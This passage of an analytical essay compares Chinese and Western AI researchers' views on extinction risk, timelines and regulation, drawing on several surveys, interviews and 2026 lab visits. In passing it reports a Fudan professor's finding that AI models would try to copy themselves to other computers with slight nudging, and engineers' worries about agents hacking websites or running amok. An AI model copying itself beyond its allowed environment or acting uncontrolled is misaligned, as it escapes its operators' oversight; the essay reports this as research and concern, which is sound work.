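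Surveillance ranked first among the students' concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people trust the state to manage AI. Chinese authorities use cameras and facial recognition on a large scale, yet the students overwhelmingly wanted the government to regulate AI. Some may have been thinking of companies when they worried about privacy. Others may trust the government to control AI companies but not to limit its own use of the technology.

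The direct question about a threat to the human race provides better evidence of low concern, since only 17.32% of students agreed that AI could pose one. In YouGov's poll, 17% of American adults called extinction by AI very likely and another 27% somewhat likely. However, the scales differed, and Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were but reported the answers as agreement that such a threat is possible. A student who thought extinction possible but did not worry about it had no obvious answer to give. American adults were less worried than the Chinese students about AI's effects on daily life, with 72% reporting little or no worry, compared with about 49% of the students.

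### From students to researchers

Two findings suggest that AI researchers might worry even less than these students. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking University students and were less likely to expect it to surpass human intelligence. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, people who worked in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk. But Corvino and Li did not break down answers to the extinction question by field of study, so their poll can't show whether future AI researchers answered differently from future lawyers.

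The two Chinese surveys also seem to contradict each other, because 68.41% of Zeng and Sun's respondents saw an existential risk and only 17.32% of the students saw a threat to humanity. Some of that gap probably comes from the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, while Corvino and Li asked about machines with AI in general, and half of their students did not expect AI to become more intelligent than people or were unsure. Someone who thought strong AI would be deadly but impossible could say yes in the first survey and disagree in the second. The questions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 51 percentage points. The respondents were also different people, Zeng and Sun had recruited partly through friends, and the students answered after ChatGPT's release.

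## Chinese and Western researchers answering the same questions

When two groups answer the same questionnaire, its wording can't explain a difference between them. AI Impacts' conference surveys come closest to a direct comparison of Chinese and Western researchers, although they group respondents by where they took their first degree. The results suggest that respondents educated in China, and in Asia generally, expect very capable AI sooner than those educated in North America. There is no sign in the results that Asian-educated respondents worry less about extinction.

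### The forecasts of 2016

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 28 years (about 2044) among respondents with undergraduate degrees from China and 76 years (about 2092) among those with undergraduate degrees from the United States.

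Each of these medians is the year by which a group's average forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance, so it doesn't show what a typical member thought. Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves within each group. A few people who think HLMI will take centuries can make the median much later, so the American figure may be partly due to a minority of strong doubters.

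China and the United States had the most respondents, but neither group was large. The HLMI question received 259 answers, according to Grace and colleagues' later paper. Graduates of Asian universities made up 30.5% of the survey's respondents and graduates of North American universities 25.4%. If the proportions were the same for this question, about 66 answers came from the North American group and 79 from the Asian group, of which the Chinese respondents were only a part.

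Asian graduates as a whole gave a median of 30 years, close to the Chinese figure, and North American graduates gave 74. The gap remained when Grace and colleagues controlled for citations, seniority, gender and the form of the question. They estimated that North American graduates expected to wait almost three times as long as comparable Asian graduates.

The gap was much smaller for some other milestones. The table shows how many years after 2016 each group thought machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do the work.

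| Milestone | Asia | North America | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon's job | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| HLMI (every task) | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| Every job | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| AI researcher's job | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |

Some of these forecasts contradict each other. If machines can do every task better than people by 2046, they can do AI research by then too. Yet Asian graduates thought the AI researcher's job would take 109 years to automate. European graduates thought it would take 80 years, less than either group in the table.

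Far fewer people answered the questions about jobs, and only 97 answered the one about every job, perhaps 30 of them with Asian degrees. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the contradiction, because respondents in every AI Impacts survey from 2016 to 2023 expected every job to be automated more than sixty years after HLMI. Among Asian graduates in 2016, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the date by 74 years, more than the 44-year gap between them and the North Americans. The Chinese median of 28 years is therefore better evidence of a difference between the groups than of when Chinese-educated researchers expected machines to overtake people.

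### The dates in 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and each time Asian graduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American graduates. The 2023 groups were much larger, with 624 forecasts from Asian graduates, 499 from Europeans, 414 from North Americans and 72 from people educated elsewhere. Grace and colleagues found that the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all the others combined.

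The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, while the 11-year gap in 2023 was between Asia and the rest of the world, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank from 44 years to 11. European graduates' answers fell between those of Asian and North American graduates in 2016, so comparing Asia with everyone else that year would also have produced a gap smaller than 44 years.

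The form of the question again made a larger difference than the respondents' region. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so the 17-year difference comes from the question alone. The regional comparison is still informative because random assignment should have spread both forms evenly across the regions.

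AI Impacts fielded a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the 2023 figures are not its latest.

### Extinction and the long run

In 2023 the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10% among researchers educated in Asia. It was 5% among those educated in North America and also 5% among those educated in Europe. This is the surveys' most direct comparison of how likely these groups think an existential catastrophe is.

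But a small difference between groups can double a median, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. When Grace and colleagues asked their full sample about future AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. When they asked about human inability to control advanced AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The share giving at least 10% could differ just as little between Asian and Western graduates, or it could differ much more.

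The answers to another question in the same survey show no such gap. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the median for each outcome.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
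| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In this table, Asian graduates were as worried as others about the worst outcome and more hopeful about the rest. Their 5% is hard to reconcile with the 10% they gave on the extinction question. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% even when HLMI exists can't consistently put the overall chance at 10%, unless they think weaker AI could also end humanity. Some respondents may have counted a permanent loss of power as merely bad, although the extinction question treated it as equivalent to extinction. The mismatch is milder in the full sample, where 38% gave the worst long-run outcome a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41–51% in the three versions of the extinction question.

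Such medians also vary between surveys of similar people. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, according to Grace and colleagues, whereas AI Impacts found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A difference of a few percentage points between two groups is therefore weak evidence that their views differ.

These results still count against the view that Chinese researchers worry less about extinction than Western ones, because Asian-educated authors gave an equal probability on one question and a higher one on the other. But "Asia" covers more than China, so the Chinese-educated authors may have been less worried than the rest of the group. In 2016 Chinese and Asian graduates gave nearly the same date for HLMI, but their answers on extinction may have differed more.

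### Nearer harms and safety research

Chan and others think that Chinese developers worry mainly about deepfakes, lost jobs and other near-term harms. The 2023 survey suggests that researchers elsewhere have similar priorities. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents from all regions how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern alone.

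Respondents also said how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which the survey defined as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems. In 2023, 70% wanted it to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues' preprint compares the regions on dates, long-run outcomes and extinction, but not on this question. They have published the anonymised answers, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison. Even if respondents in different regions agreed on the priority of safety research, they might still disagree about catastrophe, because the definition also covers work on making models easier to interpret and, in one version of the question, work on reducing bias.

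### Who replied

Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than others to take part. In 2016 Asian graduates made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of a random sample of nonrespondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 2023 Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents and found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as invited authors in general. The overall response rate was 15%, so the rate in Asia was probably about 13%.

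Payment may have contributed to this. In a pilot, many more people responded when offered $50, so Grace and colleagues offered it to everyone. In some countries, however, the payment service only let people donate the money to charity, so authors there had less reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

The lower response rate matters only if the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did. The difference in response rates is too small to explain an 11-year gap in forecasts by itself.

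### The survey from University College London

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London can identify which respondents work in China. These respondents were the third-largest national group, behind those in the United States (25%) and the United Kingdom (11%). The questionnaire was only in English, which may have put some people off, although everyone invited had published in English.

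Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues coded the free-text answers into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

Counting related categories would raise the 3% to at most about 8%, since another 4% worried about alignment and control and 1% about disempowerment. One of the disempowerment answers predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which many people would call an existential risk.

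O'Donovan and colleagues report no separate results for respondents in China. They tested whether worries differed by gender, sector, optimism, opinion of the public's understanding, and belief that AGI is inevitable. They checked only one country separately, the United Kingdom, to compare researchers with the British public, and they found no substantial differences.

The worldwide figure of 3% is very weak evidence about the Chinese respondents. About 126 people named existential risk, and about 301 of those who gave a country worked in China, so in principle the share of Chinese respondents who named it could be anything from zero to more than 40%. It was probably closer to 3%, but the only reason to think so is that extreme differences between countries are unusual.

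The same survey found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% thought the risks are greater. The question was broader than the one Corvino and Li asked students in Beijing, because the 87% includes people who saw an even balance. Still, AI researchers across the world are clearly optimistic too, so the students' optimism is weak evidence that Chinese people who know about AI are unusually relaxed about it.

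### Did Chinese respondents expect strong AI later?

Zeng and Sun concluded from their 2021 survey that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later than people in other countries do. That seems to contradict AI Impacts' finding that Chinese-educated authors expected HLMI decades earlier than American-educated ones. The apparent contradiction comes from how Zeng and Sun compared their results with foreign ones.

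In a Chinese survey, 89% of respondents chose one of the dates offered for the arrival of strong AI, the last of which was "after 2120". The researchers compared this with a foreign figure, the year by which experts put the probability of human-level AI at 90%. The two aren't comparable, because the 89% is a share of respondents and the 90% is a degree of confidence. The 89% also includes everyone who chose any date, however distant, so it shows how many people expected strong AI eventually, not when most of them expected it.

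Suppose Zeng and Sun put their question to 100 researchers. Sixty choose a date around 2050, 25 choose one around 2080, four choose "after 2120" and 11 choose no date. The total reaches 89% only if it includes the four people who chose "after 2120", so the group appears to expect strong AI some time after 2120. Now suppose the same 100 people name the year by which they are 90% sure strong AI will exist, and their median answer is 2100. Anyone who compared the two results would wrongly conclude that these people expect strong AI later than they do.

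A fairer comparison would be between the date by which half of the Chinese respondents expected strong AI and the year by which foreign experts saw a 50% chance. Even then, a researcher asked for a single date may give the most likely one, which need not be the year in which their probability passes 50%. The definitions would also have to match, since people should expect strong AI sooner than HLMI. And most of Zeng and Sun's respondents worked outside AI, whereas the foreign figure came from experts.

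Zeng and Sun's remaining result, that few of their respondents expected strong AI within ten years, is broadly consistent with the other surveys. The Chinese-educated respondents in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2044, so most of them would probably not have chosen a date before 2031 either. Zeng and Sun's data don't show whether Chinese researchers expect strong AI sooner or later than Western ones.

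### Do earlier dates go with greater worry?

Chan attributes Chinese companies' calm to their belief that a takeoff is a long way off. If he is right about how timelines affect worry, people who expect powerful AI soon should generally fear it more. That is plausible, because an early date leaves less time to make the technology safe. But people may also expect rapid progress because they are confident in the technology, and that confidence could make them more hopeful about its effects.

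The 2023 regional results fit both ideas. Asian graduates expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability to extinction, but also a higher probability to extremely good outcomes.

Changes over time fit less easily with a simple link between dates and worry. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but their median probabilities of extinction stayed the same on the two versions of the question asked in both years. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the added conferences held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

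Comparing individual researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Thinking AGI is inevitable is not the same as expecting it soon, but the result again shows that belief in very capable AI can go with both more fear and more enthusiasm.

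AI Impacts' forecasts are also limited evidence against Chan's premise that Chinese researchers think powerful AI is far away. His argument is about companies in China, and many of the Asian-educated authors lived elsewhere. It is also about a takeoff, and someone can expect HLMI soon without expecting a takeoff. For example, an engineer at DeepSeek might think machines will do every task better than people by 2040, but still believe they will improve slowly enough for people to stay in control.

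## Whether senior scientists speak for the engineers

The Chinese scientists who have warned most clearly about extinction, such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, are senior professors. Many of the people who train China's leading models are in their twenties, and very few company engineers have signed the scientists' joint statements. If professors and engineers hold different opinions, each reading of the evidence could be right about one of the groups. Most of what outsiders know about the engineers comes from conversations: a few interviews, a group tour of Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026, and reports by journalists.

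### One professor among 25 interviewees

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. "Intelligence explosion" is another name for a takeoff. They invited 182 people. They found some through papers on self-improving AI and some through conference workshops, and reached ten through their own contacts or earlier interviewees' recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed the same list of questions.

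Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues looked for people who had already thought about the subject, so the 80% is not an estimate for the whole field. It is also little evidence about China. Their "frontier" companies are only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the one participant they identify as working in China was a university professor there.

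This professor had posted on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, about an intelligence explosion and found that readers thought it impossible or years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make some money with AI. Other participants who knew Chinese research communities also reported widespread scepticism, but Field and colleagues call their own comparisons between countries speculative.

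The professor does not seem to have shared this scepticism. When asked what full automation would look like, the professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck in research, that companies would try to remove them "by all means", and that researchers would then become irrelevant. So the study's only interview from China is with a worried academic, who gives a secondhand account of the views of people who are not worried.

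One interview can support very little. If only one in twenty Chinese professors held this professor's opinions, an interviewer who picked one at random would still have a 5% chance of finding someone who did, so the interview shows little more than that at least one professor thinks this way. Field and colleagues also did not pick at random. The professor may be more useful as a source on what others think, having presumably discussed the subject with many people. But Weibo readers are not AI engineers, and a company's interest in selling applications doesn't show what its staff fear.

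The professor's description may also be out of date. Qian reports that more and more Chinese AI scientists see self-improvement as a promising, if slow, route to AGI. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the heads of Chinese laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement openly. Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, their engineers could work on self-improvement every day without expecting it to produce anything that people could not control.

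### A tour of the laboratories

In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British AI writers and researchers met staff at companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media organised the trip. Several of the travellers published accounts, including Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* and China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, in the newsletter Lingua Sinica. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote the Interconnects account. The travellers attended many of the same meetings, so agreement between their accounts is not independent confirmation.

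Some of the people they met were very junior. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by Kevin Xu, who was also on the trip, describes interns in their mid-twenties who do much of the work at the leading laboratories. Most are PhD students, and they spend a year or two at a company with the same access to data and computing power as its employees. Most had never studied abroad but could discuss technical subjects in English without much difficulty. They are Chinese AI researchers in the strict sense, unlike many of the Asian-educated authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

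Lambert asked researchers about the economic effects and long-term social risks of AI. Far fewer had developed opinions on these subjects than he was used to in the United States, and few wanted to influence what happened. They thought their job was to build the best model. He writes that his more philosophical questions met with "a simple confusion", even in long conversations with people who spoke excellent English.

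Lambert at first thought the researchers were reticent out of humility and did not want to comment on matters they knew little about. On 7 May he corrected the article and wrote that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organised. Under either explanation, a researcher might have had worries and kept them private. Lambert's account is good evidence that these researchers rarely talk about long-term risks with foreign visitors, but weaker evidence that they rarely think about them.

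China Chatbot reports more direct statements from technicians at Moonshot, who called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because the company had too little computing power to build a superintelligent model. One of them worried more about AI's effect on jobs than about existential risk. He defined AGI as the point at which AI could do his job as well as he could, a far lower bar than AI Impacts set for HLMI.

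These remarks are more credible because they were unlikely to help the company. The hosts wanted to make a good impression, and an anonymous source told The Beijing News that the visit was a chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. A company trying to reassure foreign customers would presumably prefer its staff to say they took safety very seriously.

Some engineers met on the same tour worked hard on safety in a narrower sense. A developer who trained AI agents at one company said the main challenge was to stop them hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. Technicians elsewhere had worked on controlling agents for months before the Cyberspace Administration issued guidance on the subject. Western researchers would probably classify some of this work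 as addressing loss of control. An engineer may therefore consider research on superintelligence a waste of time while working to keep AI systems under their operators' control.

The visitors usually met only a few people at each company, and China Chatbot doubts that they were always representative. Some meetings took place in conference rooms, where it was hard to ask anything sensitive. After the trip, the newsletter asked how far statements about AGI by senior scientists such as Yao and Gao Wen represent the companies building the technology. The visits give some reason to think that these statements don't represent the views of Moonshot's technicians, but can't show the same for several thousand other engineers.

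### Engineers who don't fit the pattern

In a reply to Lambert's article, a reader who claimed to work at one of the Chinese laboratories thought Lambert had missed the rivalry between them because people did not want to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, which they said requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence". In practice, they wrote, a pure engineering mindset often overwhelms social, political and moral perspectives.

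The comment supports Lambert's description of the culture, but it also shows that someone who apparently works in it is troubled by it. That person might well not have mentioned this in a conference room.

*Topology of "China AI"* describes another exception, an engineer called H who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He debates on LessWrong, where people have argued for many years about AI and human extinction. H learned about these arguments without a professor or a government introducing him to them, and other engineers who read English could do the same. We can't tell from H and the anonymous reader how common such people are.

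### What other visitors heard

Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes conversations with researchers and company leaders, and visits to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. He chose not to name the people he met. He doesn't speak Chinese, and found the live interpreting of one panel too rough to understand. He paid for his own flights and hotels, but Anthropic sponsored the episode. The sponsorship is a reason for caution about the episode's praise of Anthropic's safeguards, but it probably matters less for what Labenz heard from Chinese researchers.

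In a meeting at one large technology company, senior leaders insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. They had an AI agent that read the American debate about AI safety and sent them a daily report. The people Labenz lists at the meeting were the heads of marketing, communications and AI security and the company's top lawyer. Apart from the head of security, their jobs are to protect the company's reputation and legal position, so what they said is better evidence of its official position than of what its engineers believe.

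Labenz heard that start-ups were less interested in safety than the large companies, mainly because they were racing to catch up. He suspects that being behind reassures some of them. They may reason that if an American model has been on the market for a year without causing a disaster, a Chinese model with the same abilities won't cause one either. This reasoning applies only to abilities that an American company has already made widely available, so it would be less reassuring to a start-up that took the lead.

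Labenz spoke with a professor who had published many papers on AI safety. He asked whether the professor's colleagues talked over lunch about their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. The professor said they did not, and was surprised to hear that Americans did. The colleagues also didn't really read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about runaway AI, which the professor considered too political. So even a Chinese scientist who works on AI safety full-time may not use the terms Americans use to express their worry. A visitor who listened for those terms would underestimate how many people shared the concern.

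WIRED's June 2026 article, *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, seems to point the other way. Its author, Will Knight, attended an AI conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's high-tech district, with sessions on subjects from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. He also visited companies and laboratories, where people often brought up safety.

On WIRED's podcast, Knight later said that people in China had worried that hackers would misuse AI agents or that agents would run amok, and that some had mentioned AI trading systems that could crash financial markets. He thought such accidents concerned them more than AI taking over. He also met a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who had found that AI models would try to copy themselves to other computers with "a little bit of nudging". The professor wanted to work with American researchers to prevent this.

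The most memorable line in the coverage, that AI doesn't need "a Chernobyl moment", came from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spoke at the conference. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) correctly attributes it to an MIT scientist, but anyone who remembered only the line and WIRED's headline could mistake it for a Chinese warning. Knight's account shows that Chinese researchers take dangerous agents seriously, but it gives much less support to the idea that they are close to panic about extinction.

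After the American call for slower development in September 2026, journalists asked people in China for their reactions. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at top Chinese laboratories thought an existential threat was distant, because the technology was immature and they still trailed the Americans. Qian told the newspaper that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. She also said Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

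Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy. American companies were racing to build the technology they called dangerous. But a developer could think the people who gave the warning were hypocrites and still think the warning was true.

### Whether the gap runs the other way in China

Field and colleagues found that, in the West, company researchers took the idea of an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. All the participants at frontier companies said it was regularly discussed at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Among the academics, one PhD student said that people who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Participants suggested that the difference arose because company researchers had seen progress overtake earlier doubts, and because researchers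 who believed most strongly in the technology tended to leave universities for companies. Sceptics added that companies had an interest in impressing investors with bold predictions.

In China the gap seems to run the other way, with university professors worried and company engineers relaxed, but this compares some of China's most eminent scientists with interns and technicians. Field and colleagues' nine academics were three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five PhD students. Yao's Western co-signatories, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are eminent professors too.

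Universities in the two countries look more alike when one compares people of similar standing. The Chinese professor who was surprised by talk of p(doom) would probably fit in among the Western academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed. The bigger difference may be between the companies. Staff at the leading American companies talk about a takeoff, and their leaders approve of such talk, while the visitors to Chinese laboratories found that most people there had little to say about it.

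That difference has several plausible explanations besides the shortage of chips. Afra Wang, who was on the same tour as Lambert, argues in *Mandate of AI* that China has an unspoken social contract under which companies build the technology, while the state and the academic institutions it supports think about lost jobs, inequality and what AI means for human life. An engineer who accepts this division of labour may consider extinction a serious problem but think others should deal with it.

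Labenz points to China's lack of independent safety organisations. In the United States, a few wealthy donors funded nonprofits that worked on AI risk when it was still a fringe subject. China has nothing comparable, so most of its safety research comes from universities. Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose from a couple per month in 2023 to 50 to 60 per month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database. Academics would therefore be the most visible Chinese voices on AI risk even if company engineers were equally worried in private.

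The two groups are also hard to separate. According to Lambert, a large share of the core contributors at Chinese laboratories are still students, and the interns Xu describes belong to both a university and a company. Some of them may have supervisors who publish on AI safety. A survey that asked for their main affiliation could count them as academics, even though they spend their days training commercial models.

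### Shares and reasons

Interviews and visits can't show what share of Chinese engineers worry about catastrophe. If a visitor spoke to five people at each of ten companies, 45 of the 50 might say that they never think about extinction. The visitor couldn't conclude that this is true of 90% of engineers, because the companies chose who would attend and some of the 45 may have been unwilling to admit that they do think about it. Lambert's statement that "far fewer" Chinese researchers have developed opinions about social risks is an informed impression that isn't based on a count.

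A few conversations can still disprove a sweeping claim. H and the anonymous reader show that some people in Chinese companies do think about superintelligence, and Moonshot's technicians show that not everyone there shares Yao's fears.

Conversations also reveal people's reasons better than most surveys do, and those reasons suggest what might change their minds. The technicians at Moonshot were calm because they lacked the computing power to build a superintelligence, so more chips or more efficient training methods should make them worry more. Engineers who think the danger will appear in America first should worry more if their own models take the lead, or if a serious accident happens in America. But someone who thinks extinction is the state's problem would have no reason to act differently in either case, unless the state asked them to. A survey that recorded only whether these people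 were worried would not distinguish between them.

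## What researchers say about regulation and open release

An AI researcher can want the government to regulate AI, oppose a pause in its development, and still think companies should publish their models for anyone to download, so an answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others. In an April 2023 poll, people in China answered questions about regulation and a pause. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors which governments and companies they trusted, and which parts of their research should be shared. No known poll or interview included a question to Chinese AI researchers about how dangerous they think open-weight release is.

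### The poll on a pause

Soon after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, Yi Zeng's organisation, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, surveyed people in China about the proposal. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports 566 answers to the anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April, from most of the country's provinces. Two of its four authors, Zeng and Kang Sun, had also run the 2021 survey, and Zeng had signed the letter.

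Of all respondents, 27.39% supported the pause the letter proposed. Another 5.65% wanted to stop all research on large models for six months, bringing total support for a pause to 33.04%. Slightly fewer, 30.57%, opposed a pause, and 29.51% did not think it would be effective. Among AI researchers, including those who worked on large models, more than 27% supported one of the two pauses.

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence describes the figure 45.71% in two ways. In one passage it is the share of large-model practitioners who opposed a pause, and in another it is the practitioners' share of all opponents. The first must be right, because there were 173 opponents and no whole number out of 173 makes 45.71%, whereas 32 out of 70 does. The practitioners' support for mandatory governance, 81.43%, also equals 57 out of 70. The poll therefore probably included about 70 large-model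 practitioners in China.

Americans seemed much keener on a pause, though the two polls asked different questions. On 3 April, while the Chinese poll was under way, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. That is more than in the YouGov polls that Corvino and Li cite, and about twice the Chinese figure. But YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, then asked only whether they would support or oppose a pause. The Chinese respondents could also answer that a pause wouldn't work, and some of the 29.51% who did might have supported one if they had been asked YouGov's question.

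The respondents' written comments also show why a vote for or against a pause is weak evidence of how much someone fears catastrophe. Some supporters feared a loss of control or the destruction of humanity, but others mentioned unemployment, misuse or the secrecy around large models. Some opponents thought that the benefits outweighed the harms, that China should govern the technology while developing it, or that large models were overrated. Others said a pause would be impossible to carry out, which someone could believe while fearing catastrophe as much as any supporter.

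Regulation was much more popular than a pause. 90.81% of respondents said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. The figure was 81.43% among large-model practitioners and 93.22% among other AI professionals. Even among the 173 people who opposed a pause, 82.66% wanted a mandatory framework. A year later, 85% of the students surveyed in Beijing supported regulation, while 35% supported a pause.

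### Whom researchers trust

People who support regulation may not trust the government to do it. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent rated only five organisations, so the groups are small. The table gives the average rating by place of first degree, with the number of answers in brackets. The Asian column includes the Chinese graduates.

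| Organisation | All | China | Asia | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 0.38 (115) | 1.30 (14) | 0.61 (37) | 0.14 (27) | 0.25 (31) |
| US government | 0.94 (113) | 1.00 (19) | 0.99 (39) | 1.08 (23) | 0.87 (33) |
| Chinese military | 0.38 (66) | 1.01 (16) | 0.72 (23) | 0.27 (24) | 0.23 (6) |
| US military | 0.68 (60) | 0.56 (15) | 0.59 (26) | 0.92 (17) | 0.71 (7) |
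| United Nations | 1.74 (122) | 1.85 (19) | 1.58 (42) | 1.73 (22) | 1.81 (33) |
| European Union | 1.98 (114) | 2.06 (16) | 2.15 (34) | 1.64 (25) | 1.96 (28) |
| Intergovernmental research bodies | 2.08 (114) | 2.09 (12) | 1.89 (33) | 2.13 (25) | 2.22 (30) |
| Scientific associations | 2.12 (104) | 2.21 (15) | 2.23 (37) | 1.92 (23) | 2.23 (22) |
| Tencent | 0.69 (116) | 1.59 (17) | 1.04 (40) | 0.54 (23) | 0.54 (30) |
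| Alibaba | 0.57 (131) | 1.31 (18) | 0.81 (42) | 0.41 (32) | 0.41 (37) |
| Baidu | 0.50 (134) | 1.00 (19) | 0.65 (46) | 0.44 (32) | 0.33 (29) |
| Google | 1.35 (131) | 1.71 (17) | 1.61 (43) | 1.41 (32) | 1.12 (29) |
| OpenAI | 1.50 (113) | 1.81 (21) | 1.76 (39) | 1.44 (24) | 1.36 (32) |

Graduates of Chinese universities trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and the three Chinese companies significantly more than graduates of American universities did. But their average for the Chinese government was 1.30, closer to "not too much" trust than to "a fair amount". They trusted Google more than Tencent, and scientific associations most of all. Most of the Chinese universities' graduates had probably left China, so people who stayed may trust its government more.

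The Chinese graduates answered very differently from the other Asian graduates, which is not visible in the Asian averages. Without the 14 Chinese answers, the Asian average for the Chinese government is only about 0.2, based on the other 23 graduates. The Asian average therefore can't represent Chinese views on this question, which is a reason for caution about the Asian averages in the AI Impacts surveys too.

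Zhang and colleagues also asked about military and intelligence work, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). All groups opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, with averages of −0.89 among Chinese graduates (41 answers), −1.24 among Americans (65) and −1.46 among Europeans (83). Chinese graduates slightly supported work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (0.21, 43 answers), while Americans (−0.34, 65) and Europeans (−0.52, 67) opposed it. All three groups mildly supported work on military logistics, with averages of 0.38 (40), 0.77 (68) and 0.22 (62). The questions were about the country where the respondent worked, so many of the Chinese graduates were judging research for American agencies.

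### Does support for regulation show fear of catastrophe?

The high support for regulation among Chinese researchers may have causes other than fear of catastrophe. One engineer may want regulation to stop scammers from using cloned voices to steal elderly people's savings. Another may believe that the state should oversee any important industry, as it does banks and railways.

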